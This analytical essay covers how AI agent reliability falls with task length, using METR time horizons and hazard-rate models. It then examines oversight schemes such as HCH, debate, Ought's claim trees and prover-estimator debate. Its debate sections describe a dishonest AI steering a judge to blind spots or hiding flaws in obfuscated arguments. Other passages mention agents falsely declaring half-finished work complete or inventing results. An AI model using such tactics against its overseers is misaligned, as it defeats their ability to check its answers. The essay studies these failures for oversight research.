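There is better evidence for the weak claim, that generation without correction gets worse with length. In the running-sum task, smaller models became less accurate with length even when all their earlier answers were correct. But accuracy doesn't always keep falling at the same pace, and on the DNA task it soon levelled off.

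Axiom's output, at 43.1 million lines, is far longer than any of these, and it shows that a system can produce an extremely long, correct text from autoregressive parts that often fail. It doesn't show how well those parts do without correction, because the agents could try again whenever Lean rejected their work. Lean's kernel made this output possible, but it can check only formal proofs. Nobody has a comparable checker for a legal brief or a history book, so a model that writes one has to rely on a human reader or its own ability to notice mistakes.

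## Do AI agents fail at a constant rate as tasks get longer?

Miranda proposed comparing success rates at different output lengths. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has published similar results for AI agents since March 2025, but it measures a task's length by how long a person needs to complete it instead of by tokens. Researchers have used these results to argue both for and against a constant hazard rate.

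### Measuring tasks in human time

For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a program can score them. An agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

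P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the task's length, β sets how steeply success falls, and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR calls h the 50% time horizon and measures it in the time a human needs for the task instead of in steps. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h when β is 1.

Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

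In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. A year later Claude Opus 4.6 led with about 12 hours. The estimate was also less certain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). As of October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days.

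METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Its November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The dispute over whether METR's results fit a constant hazard rate is about the older tasks, so its conclusions may not apply to work that a program can't score.

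### A half-life for agents

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this into a formula. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. Then

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h),

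and h is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the hazard rate would be about 1.2% per minute.

If an agent fails at a constant rate, doubling a task's length squares its chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the task. The subtasks can differ in length, because only their total length affects the chance of success.

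Under the formula, the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet give 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The 99% horizon would be 1/69 of the 50% horizon, as it is for steps with a low, constant error rate. If horizons double every seven months, agents would complete tasks of a given length with 99% reliability about four years after they could do so with 50% reliability.

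Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents and judged the fit by eye. His curves, which have one adjustable number instead of two, fitted better than METR's for some agents and worse for others. Ord called the evidence suggestive and asked for a formal comparison.

The formula fit people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, their success rate would fall to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. People may be better than agents at repairing mistakes. The results may also look this way because they combine people of different abilities, and the successes on longer tasks come increasingly from the stronger ones.

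### Letting the rate change

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter than Ord's:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k).

The hazard rate at length t is proportional to t^(k−1), so it is constant if k is 1, rises with length if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. At k = 0.6, the rate at ten hours is 40% of the rate at one hour.

Hamilton's estimate of k was significantly below 1 for every model, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant rate because of the results for the models. A closer fit alone wouldn't have refuted Ord's constant-rate curve, since an extra parameter can only improve a fit. Ord says the models' values cluster around 0.6, while Hamilton gives a range of 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models. Newer models had lower hazard rates at every length,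 but k hardly changed.

The table shows what each curve implies for an agent, or a person, with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success at 4 hours | Success at 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate (k = 1) | 52 seconds | 19 minutes | 6% | 0.002% |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 33 seconds | 17 minutes | 9% | 0.02% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 3 seconds | 9 minutes | 20% | 2.6% |
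| Weibull, k = 0.37 (people) | 0.04 seconds | 3 minutes | 31% | 14% |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 36 seconds | 15 minutes | 20% | 6% |

For a fixed 50% horizon, a lower k means a higher success rate on tasks longer than that horizon and a lower one on shorter tasks. Lowering k from 0.9 to 0.6 shortens the 99% horizon by a factor of ten. The figure of 0.04 seconds for people is a reason to doubt the formula for very short tasks, since nobody does a task in that time. When k is below 1, the formula's hazard rate grows without limit as t approaches zero.

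METR's curve also implies a falling hazard rate when β is 1. In that case the rate is 1/(h + t), so it halves between the start of the task (t = 0) and the 50% horizon (t = h). The rate therefore falls under both METR's curve and the Weibull, which differ mainly for very short and very long tasks.

### Why the data can't settle the extremes

Hamilton compared the Weibull with METR's curve and found that each was the better fit for seven models. METR (2026), an analysis by METR staff, tested the curves on groups of related tasks left out of the fitting. The Weibull and most versions of METR's curve predicted the results on those tasks about equally well. A version that gave every model the same slope did best, which suggests there is too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model.

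Yet Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is about a twentieth as long as that of METR's curve. Curves can differ this much at the extremes because most of the evidence lies in the middle. Suppose both curves have a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. METR's curve then has β = 1, and the Weibull has k = 0.82. For a 16-hour task, METR's curve predicts 5.9% success and the Weibull predicts 0.1%.

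By the 3/e rule, showing 99% reliability at a single task length takes about 300 independent trials without a failure. METR's set has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and repeated runs of a task aren't independent evidence about other tasks. METR doesn't report 99% horizons for this reason and because a few broken tasks could distort them.

Failures on short tasks also affect the estimates for long ones. METR's curve gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon, whereas a constant failure rate predicts a third. The METR analysis then refitted the curve as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could now be steeper. The 80% horizon rose to over two hours, about a quarter of the new 50% horizon. Much of the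 apparent fall in this model's hazard rate therefore comes from occasional failures on tasks that should be easy.

Such failures might have nothing to do with task length. Suppose an agent misreads the instructions in 2% of its attempts and otherwise fails at a constant rate. The fitted hazard rate would start high and seem to fall, and the agent would have no 99% horizon, since it would fail even the shortest tasks 2% of the time.

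The task lengths are uncertain too. The METR analysis estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between one third and three times the task's true length. The range widens to a factor of four for tasks where METR has to estimate the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. According to Metavert, reviewers judged that at least 16% of the scored successes on tasks above eight hours were illegitimate, so the success rates for the longest tasks are probably too high.

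### Do agents get safer as they work?

METR's data can't show that an agent that survives the first hour of a task becomes less likely to fail in the second, though a falling hazard rate may suggest it. The curves are based only on whether each attempt passed, not on when a failed attempt went wrong, and the one-hour and two-hour results come from different tasks.

The fall could come from mixing easy and hard tasks, even if the rate is constant within each one. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and a simple case reproduces METR's curve exactly. Let each task have its own constant hazard rate r, and let the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, so that most tasks are fairly safe and a few are very risky. The chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−rt). Averaging over r gives

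h / (h + t) = 1 / (1 + t/h),

which is METR's formula with β = 1.

Repeated runs show that tasks differ greatly. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task were a coin toss, six runs would all succeed only 1.6% of the time and all fail only 1.6% of the time. Even the mixture above predicts that, for tasks as long as the horizon, all six runs would succeed on only one task in seven and all six would fail on only one in seven.

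*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a similar result for GPT-4o on shorter customer service tasks. The model succeeded in 61% of single attempts, and it succeeded in all eight attempts on 25% of tasks. If the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have succeeded in all eight on 2% of tasks.

This pattern is expected when questions differ in difficulty, rather than when an agent sometimes recovers from errors. The hazard rate could still change within a run. Mixing tasks of different difficulty could even hide a rising rate, which researchers have found in some long calculations. To measure the rate within runs, researchers would need to record when each attempt first went wrong beyond recovery.

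Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose more steadily outside that range. Under a constant rate, an agent that succeeds 98% of the time at 2 minutes would succeed only 74% of the time at 30 minutes. If its success rate instead stays nearly level, the hazard rate seems to fall, even if the agent does nothing differently on longer tasks. Because difficulty hardly changes in this range, extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is also much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

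### A claim that success falls faster

Khanal and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Hamilton. They report that success declines faster than the product rule predicts, which they attribute to correlated errors between steps. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, with 23,392 runs in total across two setups.

Their test predicts a model's success rate on longer tasks by raising its rate on short tasks to a power that stands for the ratio of task lengths. They used 2 for medium tasks and 4 for long ones, but gave only one example of each. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33% on long ones, but it succeeded on 22%. Mistral Nemo did worse than predicted too, on medium tasks.

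The table shows the average results of the same test for all ten models. The power of 8 for very long tasks is extrapolated from the pattern and is not from the study.

| Human time | Power | Predicted success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 2 | 62% | 60% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 4 | 46% | 51% |
| 2 hours or more | 8 | 29% | 52% |

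Success rates fell below the prediction only on the medium tasks, and only slightly. On long tasks, eight of the ten models did better than predicted. Average success was slightly higher on the very long tasks than on the long ones, which neither a constant nor a rising failure rate can explain.

The predicted success rate depends heavily on the powers used. Powers of 2 and 4 roughly match the growth in the number of actions in the study's software examples, where a short task takes 4 to 6 steps, a medium one 8 to 15 and a long one 15 to 25. The ratios are much larger in human time. Every very long task takes at least 24 times as long as any short one, so a constant failure rate per minute predicts average success of at most 9%. Measured in human time, success falls far more slowly than the product rule predicts, which is consistent with Hamilton's finding.

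A task that takes a person a long time doesn't always take an agent many steps. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent. Average partial credit on document tasks fell only from 0.74 on short tasks to 0.71 on very long ones, while on software tasks it fell from 0.90 to 0.44.

### Correlation isn't enough

Even where success falls faster than the product rule predicts, correlated errors can't be the whole explanation. If each step's error rate stays the same, clustered errors fall in fewer runs, so more runs have no errors at all, as happened with the clerks who copied figures.

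Khanal and colleagues argue for the reverse. Writing c for the covariance between failures at any two steps, they give an upper limit on the chance that all N steps succeed:

exp(−eN − cN(N − 1)/2).

To see the mistake, suppose two steps each fail 10% of the time and their failures have a covariance of 0.05. Their formula gives at most a 78% chance that both steps succeed, but the true chance is 0.9² + 0.05, or 86%. They correctly showed that correlation makes the number of errors vary more from run to run, but this means more runs with no errors as well as more runs with many.

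An agent that persists in a mistake can still fail more often if it would otherwise have repaired the mistake. The product rule leaves out such repairs. Success could also fall faster because later steps are harder or because a long context raises the hazard rate. The experiment itself may have contributed, since each run had a limit on input tokens that longer tasks were more likely to reach.

### Runs that break down

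The study's partial scores give better evidence about how agents fail. Each task had three to six weighted subtasks, and a run earned credit for each one it completed. In the partial-credit figures, 53% of runs on very long tasks succeeded completely, and the average score on those tasks was 0.59. Successful runs score 1, so the failed runs must have averaged only about 0.13.

If an agent works through four equal subtasks at a constant hazard rate, stops at its first failure, and completes the whole task 53% of the time, its failed runs should score 0.33 on average. An agent that carries on after a failure should score higher. In the real runs, agents that failed tended to achieve very little, although part of the difference comes from averaging strong and weak models. A scoring program may also give no credit for useful work that the agent didn't save in the right place.

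Many failures came early. GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones. If each task had four equal subtasks, a constant failure rate that matched the model's overall success would predict 1.3% and 9.6%. DeepSeek V3 failed this early in 2% and 11% of runs, compared with predictions of 1.8% and 5.5%. Khanal and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign of correlated errors. Part of the increase is expected because the first subtask of a two-hour task is usually larger than that of a five-minute task. The rest could come from tasks that were too hard from the start or from agents that broke down early.

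Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect meltdowns, which they define as a change from coherent work to looping, self-contradiction or invented results. They did this by tracking the variety of tools an agent uses. DeepSeek V3 had meltdowns in 19% of very long runs and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, but both were among the best models. The researchers suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes get out of control.

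The detector may only be measuring how varied an agent's tool use is. In effect, it flags a set of five actions when they use at least four different tools and show more variety than before. An agent could meet that threshold while working sensibly, and the detector would miss an agent stuck repeating one tool. Khanal and colleagues haven't yet checked the detector against meltdowns that people have identified, so its rates are weak evidence about how often agents break down.

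*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes failures that could ruin a run without a long series of small errors. An agent may lose track of an earlier decision, drift from its goal or declare a half-finished job complete. It can then carry out every later action competently and still fail. The product rule can include such failures if each step is defined as an occasion when the agent could lose the goal, but the number of these occasions may have little to do with the number of actions or minutes.

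Chen and colleagues also report that the same model can complete measurably longer tasks with better surrounding software, which supplies its memory, tools and ways of recovering from errors. A hazard rate therefore describes the whole system, not just the model. Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

### Restarting after every piece

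Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent between them. They estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on very long tasks from 79.8% to 92.9%, its rate on short tasks. But 92.9% is the chance of completing one short task, and the agent must complete all of them to finish the long one.

If the pieces fail independently and nothing goes wrong between them, the chance of completing the whole task is 86% with two pieces, 80% with three and 74% with four. Splitting a two-hour task into pieces of at most five minutes takes at least 24 pieces, which lowers the chance to 17%. DeepSeek V3 would do far better by attempting the whole task at once, unless something checked each piece and let it try again.

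## What does the rule mean for checking AI answers by splitting up the question?

Cutting a two-hour task into 24 pieces helps an agent only if something checks each piece. Alignment researchers split tasks to make that checking possible. A person who can't judge an AI system's long answer may still be able to judge each small step behind it, and several proposals for overseeing very capable systems depend on that.

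HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH", is the most extreme of them. It is an imagined person who answers a question with the help of as many copies of themselves as they like. Each copy gets one subquestion and a limited time, and can consult further copies. Nobody could run the whole tree of copies, so a developer would train a model to approximate it, as in Ought's scheme.

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, uses the same kind of tree but follows only one path through it. One AI system gives an answer and the subclaims that support it. A second system disputes one of the subclaims, the first supports it with further subclaims, and they continue until a human judge can settle the point. Suppose one system tells the family that the car is cheaper, and the other objects that the tolls come to 60 euros, not 20. The judge only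 has to look up the tolls. Following one path matters because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the version of a computation that people can check may be far too long to write out, even when the AI's own version is short.

### What an error costs

The answer at the root of HCH depends on every subanswer it uses. If any error makes the final answer wrong and each node is right 99% of the time, the 364-node tree gives a right answer 2.6% of the time. In a debate over the same tree, the debaters go down five levels and the judge makes one decision. If the debaters always know which subclaims are true, only the judge can make a mistake, and the debate fails 1% of the time however deep the tree is.

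Debaters make mistakes too. If the system opposing a false answer picks out a false subclaim 95% of the time at each of five levels, it reaches the flaw in 77% of debates (0.95^5). The product rule still applies, but N is now the depth of the tree instead of its size.

This advantage shrinks if a debater can predict the judge's errors. Suppose the judge has fixed blind spots that cover 1% of possible leaves. The chance that at least one of 243 leaves falls in a blind spot is 91%. Unless the honest system has built an argument that avoids every blind spot, a dishonest system that knows where the blind spots are can attack a true answer by steering the debate to one of them, which makes debate almost as fragile as HCH.

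### Ought's claim trees

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, January 2020) tested whether people who each see only one step of an argument can together judge the whole argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false, and built a tree of supporting subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw only one step, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and rated how likely it was to be true. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed.

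The analysis covered 49 trees. Judges who saw only the claim itself did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, which meant 4.2 steps per tree on average, the results were:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 24 true claims | 10 | 14 |
| 25 false claims | 1 | 24 |

Ten of the 11 accepted claims were true, a precision of 0.91. Ten of the 24 true claims were accepted, a recall of 0.42.

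The precision is less certain than it looks, because Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the data, aiming for the highest recall with a precision above 80%. Another setting gave a precision of 60% and a recall of 50%. Even if Ought had chosen the pass mark in advance, ten true claims out of 11 accepted would be compatible with a true precision anywhere from 59% to nearly 100%. Precision also depends on the share of claims that are true, which here was about half. If only one claim in ten were true, the same acceptance rates would give a precision of 54%. The results also don't establish that two levels of argument worked better than one.

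The product rule explains the low recall. Under the chosen setting, a step passed, roughly speaking, only if its lowest rating was above 23%, so one sceptical judge could make a whole tree fail. The average tree had about 32 ratings. If each rating of a true claim independently had a 97.3% chance of being above 23%, all 32 would be above it 42% of the time.

Ought also looked for the causes of mistakes, using a pass mark that accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. In eight of the nine, judges hadn't noticed that key evidence was missing. In eight, mostly the same ones, a single step was too complicated. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but the reviewer welcomed its artistic treatment of history rather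 than its political statement. The rebutting expert could only quote from the review, which made it hard to show that something was missing.

The most common problem with the rejected true claims was that the evidence was too indirect to lay out in a small tree. For example, a film review can make it obvious over two paragraphs that the film is good without stating it in any one sentence. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees contributed to eight of the 12 rejections.

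### More steps, fewer acceptances

Suppose judges are right about each step 90% of the time, whether the step is sound or bad. They accept a true claim with four sound steps 66% of the time. They accept a false claim with one bad step only if they miss that step and pass the other three, which happens 7% of the time.

| Steps | True claim accepted | False claim, one bad step | False claim, two bad steps |
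|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 35% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 0.16% | 0.02% |

This trade-off is worthwhile if accepting a false claim is much worse than rejecting a true one, as Ought believed. But extra steps don't make an acceptance more trustworthy. In every row, judges are nine times as likely to accept the true claim as the false claim with one bad step, and 81 times as likely to accept the true claim as the false claim with two. That ratio depends on how many bad steps the false argument needs and how easily judges spot them. If a dishonest author can confine the falsehood to one step that judges pass 60% of the time, as they might when the flaw is missing evidence, the ratio falls from 9 to 1.5.

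Repeated attempts weaken the check further. A false four-step argument with one bad step is accepted 7.3% of the time, so a system that submitted ten such arguments, judged independently, would have a 53% chance of getting at least one accepted.

### Splitting up arithmetic

In Ought's experiment, the experts already knew whether the claim was true. A tree like HCH also has to find the answer. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, ran an early test of whether working in steps helps with this, using OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. The model had to evaluate nested expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, either in one go or one operation at a time, rewriting the expression after each. Working in steps raised its accuracy from 15% to 66% at depth 1, from 4% to 39% at depth 2, and from 2% to 17% at depth 3.

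A comparison with the product rule needs the number of operations at each depth, which EleutherAI doesn't list. It likens depth 1 to a standard test with two operations, and its printed examples have four, so each further level could add one operation or two. Fitting the accuracy per operation to depth 1 gives these predictions:

| Depth | Observed | One more operation per level | Two more operations per level |
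|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 39% | 54% | 44% |
| 3 | 17% | 44% | 29% |

Accuracy fell faster than either count predicts, partly because GPT-3 made more formatting errors at deeper levels, often by failing to balance its brackets. The share of malformed responses rose from 4.5% to 26% and then 46%. If all of these were wrong, accuracy among the rest was 69%, 53% and 32%. If each level adds two operations, the product rule then predicts 48% and 34% for the deeper levels, so malformed responses could explain the entire gap. If each level adds one operation, GPT-3 must also have become less accurate at each operation.

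EleutherAI reports that 34%, 59% and 80% of steps were wrong at the three depths. These figures nearly equal the shares of wrong final answers, so they probably include steps that were wrong only because of an earlier error. They therefore can't be used as per-step error rates.

A second task branched, because each function called the previous one twice. GPT-3's accuracy was 22%, 5.7% and 0.9% at depths 1 to 3. If those depths have one, three and seven nodes, the product rule predicts 1.1% and 0.003% at depths 2 and 3. If they have three, seven and 15, it predicts 2.9% and 0.05%. Accuracy was higher than predicted in both cases, perhaps because some problems were much easier than others. Some functions also made both calls with the same input, which leaves fewer separate subquestions to get wrong.

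These error rates are long out of date, but newer models face the same trade-off. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, had Llama 3 70B split problems, solve the parts and merge the results. They write the chance of a right answer as

P(right) = (split correct) × (merge correct) × (all subproblems correct).

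Splitting up a question helps only if the accuracy gained on the parts outweighs the errors made in splitting the question and merging the answers, as with the family's guess at the cost of the drive.

On short problems, the model did better without splitting. In one task, it had to pick out a given letter from each word in a list and join the letters. Splitting started to help when the list reached somewhere between 20 and 50 words if the prompt contained examples of that task, and between 10 and 20 words if it contained only examples of other tasks. The comparison method also had several attempts at each problem, so both methods used a similar amount of computation.

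Wrong answers to subproblems often carried over to the larger problem, so Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues told the model that it could fix mistakes while merging answers. Sometimes a subproblem was missing its data, and the model ignored it and solved the larger problem directly. The formula doesn't hold in such cases, because a wrong subanswer doesn't necessarily make the final answer wrong.

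### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate on a single path works if the honest system can tell which subclaim is false. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that when people debated physics questions under similar rules, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that everyone knew was wrong somewhere, though neither side could find the error. They called this an obfuscated argument.

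Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that it has prime factors, but nobody is known to have found them. A dishonest debater can claim that it has none by arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest opponent can't say which without making progress towards factoring RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range, and almost every claim the judge looks at will be true.

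Suppose exactly one leaf in the 243-leaf tree is false and nobody knows which. Each leaf is then 99.6% likely to be true, but the conclusion is certainly false. This is the earlier worst case for dependent errors, in which every run contains exactly one error. Multiplying the 99.6% figures as if the leaves were independent would give the conclusion a 37% chance of being right.

An opponent who has to guess at each level reaches the false leaf in one of every 243 debates on average. A 95% chance of finding it requires 727 debates, about three times the number of leaves. As Barnes and Christiano point out, anyone who can run that many checks may as well have the debaters write out the whole argument and check all of it.

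They concede that the judge might learn to distrust the RSA argument, since factoring is known to be hard. The physics arguments were more troubling because they looked much like honest ones. The debater picks a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, is probably true if the answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After many such picks, the debater is either defending something true or has many false premises to argue from.

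A judge who rejected every long argument that might hide a flaw would also reject good ones. In an honest argument of 30 or more steps, a dishonest opponent can insist there is an error somewhere without saying where. In the honest argument trees that Barnes and Christiano drew up, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident at a leaf to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

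They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. The same limit affects methods that approximate HCH. The UK government's AI Security Institute has made the problem part of its research programme, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists solving it as one of the conditions for debate to work.

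### Arguments that survive small errors

One proposed remedy, prover-estimator debate, changes the second system's task. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced it in 2025. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the second system, the estimator, only assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels its estimate too high or too low. The prover scores if the label is correct, and scores more the further off the estimate was. The process repeats on the chosen subclaim until a person judges the last one.

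A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is gains little from hiding it. For example, the prover might split the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claim that none contains a factor. If the smallest factor is equally likely to be in any of them, the estimator can give each range a 10% chance of containing it. Whichever range the prover picks probably doesn't contain the factor, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. Another such split reduces the error to 1 point, so the estimator wins without finding the factor.

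But a dishonest estimator can use the same trick against a true claim. If a conclusion requires 100 subclaims to all be true, the estimator can give each one a 99% chance of being true and still maintain that exactly one is false, which would make the conclusion wrong. The honest prover can then show only that each estimate is one percentage point too low.

The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires stability, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, define in a version revised in July 2026. Take the true answers to the subclaims, and introduce errors in any pattern that makes each subclaim wrong with probability at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such pattern,

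P(conclusion wrong) ≤ ρ × ε.

If all of q subclaims must be true, ρ is q, because picking one at random and getting it wrong gives each an error rate of 1/q and always makes the conclusion wrong. If the conclusion needs only a majority, ρ can be much smaller. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning the majority takes errors in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of those in favour, so ρ is 4. To make the conclusion look certainly false, a dishonest estimator would have to be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about some study, and the prover could point to that error.

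A false argument loses on average whether or not it is stable, but a true argument may also lose if it isn't stable. Like Ought's rule, then, the protocol errs towards rejecting true arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they think people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many uncertain judgements. For mathematics, where every step matters, they suggest requiring proofs in Lean.

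The guarantee against false arguments also has practical limits. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but nobody could use its procedure to build one, because the procedure needs the true answers. The bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

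### Have they solved the original problem?

Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed an error in the first version of the theorem. That version defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it, rather than the probability of each by itself. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of that version, describes a stable argument as one in which someone who gives each subclaim 90% should give the conclusion, say, 95%. If a conclusion needed ten independent subclaims to all be true, 90% for each would give it 35%.

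They also claimed that an argument can be made stable with majority votes like von Neumann's if there are enough independent pieces of evidence. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, by a writer who doesn't specialise in debate, objects that the evidence may not be independent and that the protocol can't check this. The revised paper no longer contains that construction. Its definition of stability allows for correlated errors, since the limit has to hold for every pattern of errors. If a flaw shared by all the drug studies had a 10% chance of ruining them, the definition would still limit the chance of a wrong conclusion to 40%.

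In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes thought that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step, and that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. Barnes saw more hope in the possibility that honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument for what they know, or that a better protocol might detect when the debaters could tell which branch holds a flaw. Irving agreed and wanted more experiments with people.

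Irving also gave two conditions in the replies. The two systems must have similar knowledge, because a much stronger prover could hide things from the estimator. People's judgements must also be free of systematic bias. Otherwise the full tree may give wrong answers even if someone checks every branch, and a protocol that imitates the tree can inherit the bias.

### How many debates it takes

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee that holds for each question rather than on average. The first system splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second checks whether ρ is above an agreed limit, and if it is, the first loses immediately. Otherwise, the second picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more, and they repeat the process on that subclaim, for d levels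 in total. At each level, if the claim is false, the subclaim picked is also false with probability at least 1/ρ. The second system therefore catches a false claim with probability at least ρ^(−d), even if it can't recognise which subclaims are false.

In the drug example, a liar must misdescribe at least a quarter of the studies they list as favourable, so a study picked at random from that list will be misdescribed at least a quarter of the time. The table shows the average number of debates needed to catch the best-hidden lie at five levels.

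| How each claim depends on its subclaims | ρ | Debates per lie caught (ρ^5) |
|---|---|---|
| All 3 must be true | 3 | 243 |
| Majority of 99, about two thirds true | about 4 | about 1,000 |
| Majority of 99, only 50 true | 50 | 312 million |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 9.5 billion |

When every subclaim must be true, ρ^5 equals the number of leaves, so debating saves no work over reading the whole tree. The corrected theory still allows such arguments, but checking them takes as much work as Barnes feared. If each claim needs only two-thirds of its 99 subclaims to be true, the work falls from 9.5 billion checks to about a thousand debates.

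Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it learns about the leaves only by asking for human judgements. Such a protocol needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d judgements to be right at least 95% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. For the tree with three subclaims per split, that is 219 of the 243 leaves. The proof assumes that each leaf asks a different question and that the second system has no other knowledge of the answers. If the second system can recognise a false subclaim without human judgements, it can still find the flaw in five choices.

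Both results treat the human judge as always right, which is a serious omission when lies are this hard to catch. If ρ is 4, the tree has five levels, and the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves, an honest system loses 1% of its debates and a liar who hides the flaw as well as possible loses about 1.1%. Telling the two apart without an enormous number of debates would require a judge with an error rate well below one in a thousand.
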